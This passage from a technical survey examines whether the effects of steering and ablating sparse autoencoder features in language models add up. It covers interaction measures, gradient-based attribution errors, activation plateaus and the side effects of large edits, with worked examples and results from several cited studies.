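| SAE type | Mean selectivity, Pythia | Mean selectivity, Gemma | Mean independence, Pythia | Mean independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29–0.31 | 0.25–0.29 | 0.30–0.32 | 0.23–0.24 |
| TopK | 0.53–0.84 | 0.45–0.67 | 0.49–0.60 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29–0.50 | 0.36–0.37 | 0.37–0.42 | 0.50–0.72 |

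The ranges cover SAEs trained with weak (0.1) and strong (0.9) correlation between the two chosen concept values. Every mean selectivity is below 1, partly because the denominator adds up the effects on seven to nine other concept values. At a selectivity of 0.25, these side effects total four times the intended effect, so each is on average about half as large as the intended one. That is still a lot of unintended change from steering a feature that seemed to represent a single concept. The best features had selectivity of up to 1.29.

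To test additivity, Mueller and colleagues steered a feature for a target concept (science or positive sentiment) and a feature for an unrelated concept, first in separate runs and then in the same run, at five strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. The sum of the two separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case. So the features had side effects on many concepts but almost no interaction with each other.

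Part of this result may follow from the design. Mueller and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on sentence differences at the final layer, where the probe also reads activations. If they steered there too, only the linear probe lies between the edit and the readout, so the effects have to add up. Those SAEs do score 1.00 throughout. The others are in the middle of the model, so for them additivity is a real finding about the later layers. The R² values also appear to pool all five strengths. If so, large edits dominate the variation, and an interaction that matters at small strengths could barely change R².

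### Additive effects do not show separate directions

Mueller and colleagues read the additivity as a sign that the features are "disjoint", meaning that they act on non-overlapping subspaces of the activation. That doesn't follow. Suppose the readout is an affine function of the activation, g(h) = c + w · h. Adding δ_1d_1 and δ_2d_2 together changes it by

δ_1(w · d_1) + δ_2(w · d_2)

which is the sum of the separate changes whatever the angle between d_1 and d_2. The directions could even be identical. Steering twice along one direction is perfectly additive, and the two edits share their whole subspace.

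Separate directions don't guarantee additive effects either. The AND gate's inputs a and b have an interaction of 1 even if they lie along perpendicular directions. Additivity is a property of the computation after the edited layer, so we cannot use it to determine how much the directions overlap.

For ReLU SAEs, Mueller and colleagues found a slight gap between the predicted and actual changes in some cases, which they took as evidence that the subspaces overlap slightly. A more direct reading is that the later layers were not quite affine over the range of those edits.

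The idea of the test comes from biology. Xu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data*, wanted to find pairs of genes that interact by switching off one or both and photographing the cells. They call two perturbations disjoint if the changes in the whole probability distribution of images add up:

p_12 − p_0 = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_0)

Here p_0 is the distribution without any perturbation and p_12 is the one with both. They prove that perturbations are disjoint in this sense if they act on different components of a mixture, but they do not prove the converse. The condition is far stronger than the one Mueller and colleagues tested, since it implies that changes in the average of every measurable quantity add up, rather than just changes in the logits of a few concepts.

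Xu and colleagues also point out that whether two perturbations appear to interact depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose each of two gene knockouts independently kills half the cells. Together they kill 75 per cent, not the 100 per cent that adding their separate effects would give. But each knockout changes the natural logarithm of the surviving fraction by −0.693, and both together change it by −1.386, so the effects add up on that scale.

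The same problem arises in language models when a researcher switches between logits and probabilities. Suppose two edits each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer, and together add 4. Starting at log-odds of −3, each edit alone raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.27, and both raise it to 0.73, whereas adding the two separate increases would give only 0.49. Starting at log-odds of 0, each edit alone raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but both raise it to only 0.98. The edits are therefore additive in log-odds, but in probability they are super-additive from the first starting point and sub-additive from the second. Mueller and colleagues chose log-odds partly because effects are more likely to add up on that scale. That choice is reasonable, but the result then applies to log-odds and may not hold for probabilities.

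The main conclusion still holds that feature interactions don't explain the poor selectivity in these experiments, and that a researcher who wants to claim an edit is selective has to measure its effects on other concepts. With an affine readout, the effects of several edits can add up even if the edits aren't selective. When a feature's direction overlaps with the probe's direction for another concept, editing the feature also changes the probe's output for that concept, but these changes still add up across edits.

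### Retaining subsets of sixteen features

Two features have one interaction, but sixteen have 120 pairwise interactions and many more among larger groups. For each prompt, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 features with the highest strengths at one layer and token position. They kept the contributions z_id_i of some subset S and removed those of the rest of the 16, leaving the error term and all other features in place. They then ran the rest of the model to get a readout g(S), usually the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

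There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 per prompt and used 256 of them to fit an additive model:

g(S) ≈ θ_0 + Σ_{i∈S} θ_i

The other 128 subsets served as a test. The paper's measure, the SAE additivity residual (SAR_1), is the fraction of the variance in g across subsets that the best additive model leaves unexplained. SAR_2 is the fraction left unexplained when the model also includes a term for every pair.

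If each feature is kept with probability ½, independently of the others, the variance is exactly the sum of contributions from single features, pairs and larger groups. Each single feature contributes ¼ of the square of its average effect, each pair contributes 1/16 of the square of its average interaction, and each group of n features contributes (¼)ⁿ times the square of its n-way interaction. SAR_1 is the share of the variance that comes from pairs and larger groups.

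The AND gate makes a good check. Its four values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with mean ¼ and variance 3/16. Each input has an effect of 0 when the other is off and 1 when it is on, so its average effect is ½ and it contributes ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The interaction is 1 and contributes another 1/16. Therefore

SAR_1 = (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3

The OR gate also gives 1/3, because squaring removes the sign. SAR_1 therefore doesn't depend on the starting point, which determined whether the AND gate looked super-additive or sub-additive, but it also can't distinguish the two gates.

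SAR_1 is zero for an affine readout, and in control runs with a linear readout the estimates were zero up to rounding error. For real behaviours the estimates were always positive. The main comparison covered Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and recalling facts. The median SAR_1 over 1,000 prompts ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so an additive model explained about 92 to 98.5 per cent of the variance for a typical prompt.

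Single ablations can predict joint ones less well than the additive model behind these figures does. The additive model uses each feature's average effect over backgrounds in which about half the other features are missing, while a single ablation measures the feature's effect when all the others are present. In the toy readout, SAR_1 is only 0.11, but the separate losses of 5 and 4 add up to 9, which is 50% more than the joint loss of 6.

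With 16 features the gap can be much wider. Suppose every feature has the same average effect e, every pair has the same interaction c, and there are no larger interactions. The variance is then 16 × e²/4 + 120 × c²/16 = 4e² + 7.5c². If SAR_1 is 0.04, c is about 0.15e. The effect e is an average over backgrounds in which a mean of 7.5 other features are present. A single ablation leaves all 15 others present, which adds 7.5c and raises the loss to about 2.1e. Removing all 16 features causes a loss of 16e, so the separate losses add up to more than twice the joint loss. This case is extreme, because interactions of both signs would partly cancel. Even so, a SAR_1 of 0.04 does not justify adding up the results of single ablations.

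### Whether the choice of features matters

A low residual might mean only that the later layers are nearly linear, in which case any way of dividing up the same part of the activation would give a similarly low residual. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the SAE's 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that spanned the same subspace and added up to the same total. The SAE's contributions had a lower median SAR_1 than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, but the size of the difference varied. In Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.022 for the SAE and 0.120 for the mixtures on subject–verb agreement, but 0.065 and 0.066 on judging which number is greater.

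The control mixtures leave the mean and covariance of the edited activations unchanged, so the larger residuals can't come from edits that are larger on average.

However, the lower residuals for SAE features might come partly from unequal feature strengths, rather than from the SAE having found parts that the model uses separately. A readout that depends only on whether one feature is present is always additive, however nonlinear the model is, because a straight line fits any two points. If one or two SAE features are much stronger than the rest, they may determine most of the variation in g. Random mixing spreads a strong feature's contribution over all 16 pieces, so g passes through many intermediate values and the curvature shows. Mixing only features of similar strength would help to separate these explanations.

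Adding pairwise terms improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual readouts on the test subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996, a small gain because the correlation was already close to 1. The difference is clearer when the models are used to pick the test subset with the highest readout. The additive model's pick fell short of the best by 2.7 per cent of the range on average, and the pairwise model's by 0.5 per cent.

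A pairwise model has 137 coefficients and an additive one only 17, so the pairwise model might fit better partly because it is more flexible. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the 120 pairwise terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms, and the pairwise model did better in every combination. They are more cautious about the exact residuals. Increasing the number of fitting subsets from 224 to 256 changed the pairwise residual by about 21 per cent, but the rank correlation by only 0.14 per cent.

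The residual was also usually lower at later layers. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.266 at layer 8 to 0.055 at layer 24. Random mixtures showed a similar decrease in most cases, so at least part of the decrease occurs because less computation remains after the edit. An additivity result at a late layer is therefore weak evidence about edits to early layers of the same model.

### Steering with sixteen features

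Ma and colleagues got a different result when they steered features instead of removing them. They used 16 features from an earlier steering study of Llama-3.1 8B, which had chosen them because their activity correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Each feature was in a different layer, from 12 to 30, and kept its published steering strength. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of features, using half for fitting and half for testing, and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects.

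| Model of the joint effect | Unexplained variance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise | 0.389 | 0.779 |

The additive model left nearly two thirds of the variance unexplained, and adding every pairwise interaction still left more than a third. How well each steering direction worked alone would therefore have been a poor guide to which ones to combine.

The effect of adding pairwise terms varied by subject. In chemistry, they reduced the unexplained variance from 0.92 to 0.57. In law, they raised it from 0.77 to 0.93, and they also worsened predictions in four other subjects. Adding terms can't make the best possible fit worse, so in those five subjects the extra coefficients must have overfitted the sampled combinations. The overall figure also depends on the sample. In a separate check with 256 fitting combinations instead of 512, the additive model's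 unexplained variance was 0.78.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) gives rougher evidence that steering effects don't simply add up. Under every method of combining the vectors, the traits became less visible in the generated text as more of them were steered at once. With four traits, most methods produced text that expressed them only as much as unsteered text did, or less.

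### Why steering looked additive in one study and not in the other

Mueller and colleagues found almost no interaction in steering, whereas Ma and colleagues found a great deal. The experiments differ in several ways, and no one has varied these one at a time, so any explanation for the different results is an inference.

The readout probably explains a large part of this difference. A linear probe responds smoothly to a change in the final layer. Accuracy changes only when one answer's logit overtakes another's, so two edits that each leave the answer unchanged can change it together, as in the AND gate. Even a model whose logits were perfectly additive could therefore show large interactions in accuracy. Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their main comparison, which used logits, every median residual was below 0.1. At the last layer they sampled in Llama-3.1 8B, the median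 for name copying was higher, at 0.26, but far below the 0.64 for accuracy. However, the logit experiments also differed in removing features instead of adding them, and in doing so at one layer instead of sixteen.

Edits spread over many layers have more ways to interact. An edit at layer 12 changes the activation that reaches layer 20, so it may change the effect of an edit there. When two edits are at the same layer and position, the activation changes by exactly their sum, and any interaction must arise later in the network.

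The features were also different in kind. Mueller and colleagues paired features for unrelated concepts, such as science and positive sentiment. The MMLU-Pro features all came from a search for the same thing, correct answers, so they may well affect the same later computations. And there were sixteen of them. When Ma and colleagues repeated their analysis with different numbers of steering features, the additive model left 0.26 of the variance unexplained with six features and 0.79 with twenty. (With features already active on the prompt, the increase was much smaller, for example from 0.021 to 0.032 in name copying.)

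The size of the edits doesn't obviously explain why the two studies differ. Mueller and colleagues steered at up to five times a feature's maximum, where one might expect nonlinear effects to be strongest, and still found additive results. When Ma and colleagues halved the size of the contributions they removed, the residual fell in eight of nine cases, which suggests that larger edits usually interact more. Something else in Mueller and colleagues' design must have outweighed the effect of edit size, perhaps the probe or the choice of unrelated concepts.

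### Three-way ablation in a model of single cells

Starting points matter most when a researcher uses ablation to decide whether features work together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity from about 100 million single cells, with genes in place of words. He chose eight triplets of SAE features, with one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven triplets, all three features belonged to the same biological pathway, such as cell division. He ablated each feature alone, each pair and all three, in 200 cells per condition, and measured the effects on SAE features at layer 17.

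The main measure compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

where each d is a standardised difference between the ablated and the normal strengths of a layer-17 feature. Among 5,000 measured effects, 94.1 per cent were sub-additive, 5.8 per cent additive and 0.14 per cent (7 cases) super-additive. For same-pathway triplets the average ratio was 0.75 for pairs and 0.59 for all three. Kendiukhov concludes that the circuits are highly redundant and contain "no higher-order logical gates" that need several pathway features at once.

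The AND gate is a counterexample to that inference. The output of a gate that needs three features, ReLU(a + b + c − 2), falls by 1 whether one, two or all three features are removed, so its ratio is 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets. A perfect three-way gate would therefore count as strongly sub-additive in this test. Once two of its features are gone, removing the third has no further effect, and Kendiukhov's measurements for the third feature were also close to zero for most triplets.

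A mixture of separate and joint effects can even reproduce the averages he reports. Take

g = 0.28(a + b + c) + 0.22(ab + ac + bc) + 0.28abc

Removing one feature causes a drop of 1.00, removing two causes a drop of 1.50, and removing all three causes a drop of 1.78. The ratios of the combined drops to the sums of the single-feature drops are 1.50/2 = 0.75 and 1.78/3 = 0.59. Every interaction term in this formula is positive, so the features act jointly. This doesn't show that Geneformer computes anything like this, only that ratios like these can't rule it out.

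The near absence of super-additive effects counts against backup, where one feature makes up for the loss of another. Two features that back each other up form an OR gate, so removing either one alone has little effect but removing both has a large one. "Redundancy" is therefore a misleading name for the pattern if readers take it to mean spare copies.

Several other mechanisms would produce the same pattern without any AND gate:

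- The features may form a chain. If the layer-0 feature helps to produce the one at layer 5, ablating the first already weakens the second, and ablating both removes little more. Taking the three features from different layers makes this quite likely.
- Some effects may have reached a floor. The SAEs at layer 17 keep only the 32 highest scores, so once an ablation has pushed a feature out of that group its strength is zero and can't fall any further.
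- Effects with opposite signs cancel. If three ablations change a target by +1, −0.5 and +0.5 and the changes add up perfectly, the joint effect is 1 and the sum of the absolute values is 2. The ratio is then 0.5, and the measure classes a perfectly additive case as sub-additive.

Kendiukhov also defines a signed three-way interaction, d_ABC − d_AB − d_AC − d_BC + d_A + d_B + d_C, which avoids the cancellation problem. For the three-input AND gate, with losses written as −1, it equals −1 − (−3) + (−3) = −1, and this nonzero value would reveal the gate. However, he uses the ratio to classify effects as sub-additive or super-additive. A more direct test of whether a pathway needs several features together would start from cells in which none of them is active and switch them on singly and jointly, since an AND gate would respond only to the full set.

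## How outputs respond to small edits

Even a single edit can be hard to predict, because the readout may respond very differently to two edits of the same size. Stability limits the change in output to at most L|δ| for an edit δ no larger than r, but this bound can be too loose to be useful.

### A true bound that rules nothing out

Take the response

g(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(z − 1)))

which stays near 0 for small z and switches to nearly 1 around z = 1. Moving z from 0 to 0.4 changes g by less than 0.00001. Moving z from 0.8 to 1.2, a step of the same size, changes it by about 0.96. The curve is steepest at z = 1, where its slope is 5, so L = 5 is valid everywhere. For a step of 0.4 the bound is then 5 × 0.4 = 2. But g always lies between 0 and 1, so no step of any size could change it by more than 1.

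A smaller range r allows a smaller L. Starting from z = 0:

| Range r | Steepest slope within it, L | Change the bound allows, Lr | Actual change from 0 to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.00012 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 |
| 0.6 | 0.0067 | 0.0040 | 0.0003 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.018 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The bound is informative up to about 0.8 and useless at 1. Someone who knows the formula can predict this, but testing only edits up to 0.4 gives a flat line that doesn't show how close the steep part is.

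General-purpose bounds are much looser for a real transformer. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes training models with a guaranteed bound on L from input to output. A model with 145 million parameters and L below 10 reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text. To match the 39.4 per cent of an ordinary baseline, the bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴. The true steepest slope may be far smaller, but researchers can't predict anything from a bound that large.

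### Where the output can jump

At a jump, no finite L works, because the output changes by the same amount however small the edit across the jump is. Jumps can occur in two places in a feature-intervention study.

A small edit can make an SAE encoder's output jump. Many encoders use JumpReLU, which *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) defines as x · 1[x > τ]: it keeps a score x that exceeds the threshold τ and sets any other to zero. With τ = 0.5, a score of 0.499 gives a strength of 0, and a score of 0.501 gives 0.501. A TopK encoder, which keeps only the k highest scores, jumps whenever one feature overtakes another at the cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures how far features are from these boundaries and how often they drop out when someone rephrases the text without changing its meaning. In a public JumpReLU SAE, the drop rate was 61.8 per cent for features nearest their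 threshold and 1.5 per cent for those farthest from it.

This jump comes before z_i, so it leaves stability intact, but it does affect the size of the edit, since zero ablation sets δ = −z_i. Two paraphrases with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 get ablations of size 0 and 0.501. If the readout is the strength of an SAE feature in a later layer, as in Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer, that feature's jump lies between the edit and the readout, and stability can fail outright.

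The other place is the choice of the next token under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. If the top two logits are 5.00 and 4.95, an edit that narrows the gap by 0.04 leaves the token unchanged, but one that narrows it by 0.06 changes it. Rounding errors alone can change the token. Du (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models in two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware, and between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts gave different outputs. Whether a token flipped depended mainly on the gap between the top two logits, relative to how far the rounding moved them. Changing the number of prompts that the hardware processes at the same time can also flip a token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports a median gap of 0.125 at such flips.

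Longer outputs compound the problem because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so after one flip the model is continuing a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how often a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics problems diverged across hardware configurations. Over 90 per cent did in a 16-bit format, often early on, compared with 2.2 per cent in a 32-bit format. A researcher who edits a feature and compares the generated texts therefore needs to know how often the texts would differ without the edit. For example, a single flip can lower the shared-token measure that Miller and colleagues used for interference.

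Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities removes the jump from the average readout. Each token's probability changes smoothly with the logits, so the average of a bounded readout over many samples of fixed length also changes smoothly, though perhaps steeply. Measuring a logit difference at one position avoids both the jump and the steepness.

### Estimating effects from the gradient

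Measuring the effect of every feature exactly takes at least one run of the model per feature. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

change in g ≈ (z_i′ − z_i) × ∂g/∂z_i

A first-order estimate of an edit's effect on the output is the change in the feature's strength times the gradient at the unedited activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features at once. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this estimate to rank sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Pythia-70M by their effect on the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The estimates were accurate for most features but too small in the first multilayer perceptron and the early layers of the residual stream. The main experiments therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over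 several points (here, ten) between the feature's original and edited values.

On the switch-like curve, the simple estimate can be too small or too large. At z = 0 the slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the estimated effect of patching in a value of 1.2 is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, while the true effect is 0.98. At z = 1 the slope is 5, so the estimated effect of ablating the feature is −5, while the true effect is −0.5. Using the average of the slopes at z = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 instead gives an estimate of −0.25, which is half the true effect but much closer than −5.

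Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of such errors in real models. For an edit of size δ to one feature, the exact effect is

δ ∂g/∂z_i + ½δ² ∂²g/∂z_i² + remainder

and attribution patching keeps only the first term. Most of the error came from the way the rest of the network responded to the edit, and the curvature of the edited component's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with it. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765 and an estimated effect of 0.174. This put it 27th in the ranking instead of 7th. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The extra term isn't always an improvement, though. On the same kind of task in Pythia-410M, where the edits were large, it raised the error on the most important components from 22 to 47 per cent. Splitting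 the edit into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18 per cent.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order one. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40 per cent of all components to do so, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The score can also miss bad estimates. Ablating the feature from z = 1 in the example gives an estimate ten times too large, but z = 1 is the midpoint of the curve, where the second derivative is zero, so the score is zero as well. (Their guarantee for the score excludes this case by assuming that the second-order term isn't zero.)

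For SAE features, the evidence is more encouraging. Zhang and Wang compared estimated and exact effects for about 2,500 features at each of two layers in GPT-2 and found correlations of at least 0.9996. One likely reason is that changing a single feature usually moves the activation less than replacing the whole output of an attention head. But the test covered only one task in a small model. A correlation also depends mostly on the features with the largest effects, so a high one is weak evidence that the estimates are right for features whose estimated effects are close to zero.

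Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily reduce the error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimate for a given component tends to be wrong in the same direction across prompts for one task. This bias remains in the average, but it can be corrected. By measuring exact effects on a few prompts, they reduced the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads on a factual-completion task by 75 to 79 per cent.

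### Plateaus around ordinary activations

Real models often respond like the switch in the example, with flat stretches on either side of a steep one. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded each prompt's activation at the last position after the first layer, labelled these activations A and B, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. As α increased, the model's final activation for prompts with different meanings hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

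Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Randomly initialised models didn't have them, and the boundaries between the regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. The regions are also large. The model seemed to cross only one boundary when moving between two dissimilar prompts, although hundreds or thousands of its internal gates changed sign.

Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024) had earlier found the same flatness, termed activation plateaus, by moving activations in random directions. GPT-2's predictions barely changed until an activation from real text had turned by about 40 degrees. There was no such plateau around a randomly generated activation. Shinkle and Heimersheim's *Activation Plateaus* (2025) traced the effect in GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary,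 so edits made early in the network had the most switch-like effects. Holding the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons fixed removed the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference.

L is small within a plateau, so outputs are stable there, but the distance to the plateau's boundary varies. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped where a few layers compress activation space and where they stretch it. Activations from real text lay in compressed "basins" with stretched zones between them. They then steered English text towards Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the strength for each token so that its activation landed in the neighbouring basin. On web text, this left 6.6 per cent of tokens clearly not Chinese, compared with 8.2 per cent for the best fixed strength. This modest gain suggests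 that no single r suits every input.

Edits that combine many features may also start from, or lead to, less stable activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features and found weaker plateaus around them than around real ones, even when the artificial activations reproduced the typical overlaps between features.

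### Rotating activations towards a feature

If a model suppresses small disturbances, it should not suppress the features it uses. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions has to remove the interference between them while letting genuine signals through, so one would expect it to be more sensitive along feature directions than along others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating activations towards a direction d while keeping their length constant:

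h(θ) = cos(θ) h + sin(θ) ‖h‖ u

Here u is the part of d perpendicular to h, rescaled to length one. The experiment made the edit at layer 2, at the last token of 30 short web texts, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which the median movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of their two maximum movements.

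They then rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions. Suppose that moving h sideways by s_1 along the first direction alone breaks the plateau, and that s_2 does so along the second. For a mixed edit that moves h by x along the first and y along the second, they fitted the boundary of the plateau with

(x/s_1)^p + (y/s_2)^p = 1

If p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure edit of the same rescaled length, so neither direction is special. If p is greater than 2, the boundary bulges outwards, and a mixture needs a greater rescaled length than a pure edit to break the plateau. With p = 2, the response also depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many principal axes as the activation has dimensions, so it can't make a much larger number of feature directions all more sensitive than the directions around them.

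The results in Gemma-2-9B were:

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE decoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |

Contrastive directions, which are average differences between activations on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", had a median p of 2.30. MELBO searches without labels for directions that have large downstream effects. Differences between random texts are the strictest control because they have the same statistical shape as contrastive directions but no shared concept. Such a control matters because Heimersheim became less confident in the earlier finding about sensitive directions in GPT-2 after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*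 (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline.

For contrastive directions, the result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It remained when the edited layer, the measured layer, the threshold or the readout was changed, with mean p between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions into random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The SAE result is narrower because it covers only 33 of the most active features from one SAE in one model.

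The method was tested on a toy network with known features, which has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to 2.3–2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones. The values near 2.3 in language models could therefore reflect either a weak effect or a stronger one measured along imprecise directions, and the toy results can't show which. The toy network's activation function, the cube of tanh, is designed to nearly erase small signals (an input of 0.1 becomes about 0.001), so the test shows that the method detects this kind of error correction where it exists.

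Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also discuss other explanations. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness that training produces, or a tendency to pull activations back towards the region where activations from ordinary text lie. A high p also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

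### What the exponent means for mixed edits

Suppose s_1 = s_2, and a researcher steers with an equal mixture of two features. The fitted boundary then lies at a total distance of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times the distance for a pure edit. This is 1 for p = 2, about 1.05 for p = 2.3, and 1.41 in the limit of very large p. At the measured exponent, then, the mixture has to be only 5 per cent longer than a pure edit to break the plateau. The experiment detects the difference reliably, but for most steering it would hardly matter.

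Two edits that would each leave the model on the plateau can together take it to the boundary. In the mixture, this happens when each feature has moved by 2^(−1/p) of its own breaking distance, which is 74 per cent for p = 2.3. Adding up the two small separate effects would not predict this. A higher exponent makes it rarer, because the features behave more as though each had its own threshold. With p = 2, 71 per cent of each distance is enough, whereas for very large p, one of the edits has to reach its full breaking distance by itself.

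### A flat response from a feature the model uses

On a plateau, small edits have little effect in any direction, including the directions of features that the model uses. Rotating Gemma's activation by 20 degrees towards the feminine end of the gender direction made the model continue "The other day I met someone who" with a woman wearing earrings. A rotation too small to leave the plateau could have left the continuation unchanged, and a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the direction had nothing to do with gender. A null result only covers edits up to the size tested. (The upper end of the switch-like curve is flat too, so saturation can hide the role of a feature that is already strong.)

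The same problem affects gradient estimates because they use the slope at δ = 0, which is often well inside the plateau. This may be why Marks and colleagues found their estimates too small in early layers, where edits pass through the most layers and the plateaus are flattest. Neither they nor Shinkle and Heimersheim tested that connection. Larger edits only partly solve this, because large steering coefficients cause other problems.

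Plateaus aren't perfectly flat, however, and a comparison with random directions can reveal differences within them. For the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a larger median response than for random directions at every angle they tested. But at some angles the response was larger for only 63 per cent of the texts, so a comparison on a single prompt could easily have given the opposite result.

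## What happens as an edit grows larger

When a small edit does nothing, researchers usually try a larger one. On a plateau, this may be the only way to get a response. Published edits are often very large. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite patching experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, added vectors 1,000 units long to activations with an average length of 1,577. Edits this large can push the activation outside the range the model normally produces, and they make normalisation layers scale down the rest of the activation.

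### Leaving the range of ordinary activations

An activation can be off-distribution even when each of its coordinates has a typical value. In an example from Grant and colleagues, one class's activations fill a disc of radius r. A patch takes the first coordinate from a point on the disc's right edge and the second from a point on its top edge. The result lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also compared edited and natural activations for three common methods, including plain SAE reconstruction, and found that they differed for all three.

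Grant and colleagues call an edited activation's divergence from ordinary activations harmless when it lies in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, so the output stays the same. They call it pernicious when the edit triggers computations that ordinary text never does. The model may then give the expected answer for reasons unrelated to how it normally works.

Distance from ordinary activations is a poor way to tell whether a successful edit relies on a normally inactive pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find which edits had relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successful edits that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than other successful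 edits. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on later neurons leaving their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on a grammar task, but only for an automated search that Liu and Chen had barred from the directions carrying most of the natural variation. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss unusual combinations of individually ordinary neuron values.

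The effect of an edit depends on its path as well as its length. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes experiments with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving the activation in a straight line produced outputs unlike the model's normal ones, while moving it along a curve fitted to natural activations changed the output smoothly from one day to the next.

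### How normalisation shrinks everything else

Each attention part and multilayer perceptron receives a normalised copy of the activation, which in the simplest version means a copy rescaled to a fixed length. Suppose the activation has length H and a researcher adds αd, where d is perpendicular to it. The new length is √(H² + α²), so normalisation shrinks everything that was there before by a factor of

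H / √(H² + α²)

This is 0.995 for α = H/10, 0.71 for α = H and 0.32 for α = 3H. The later layers therefore receive a weaker signal from every other feature, even one whose direction is perpendicular to d. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, subtracting 1,000 units of one feature made the activation 1.57 times as long, with a cosine of 0.64 to the original. The original content thus reached the next layer at roughly 64 per cent of its usual scale.

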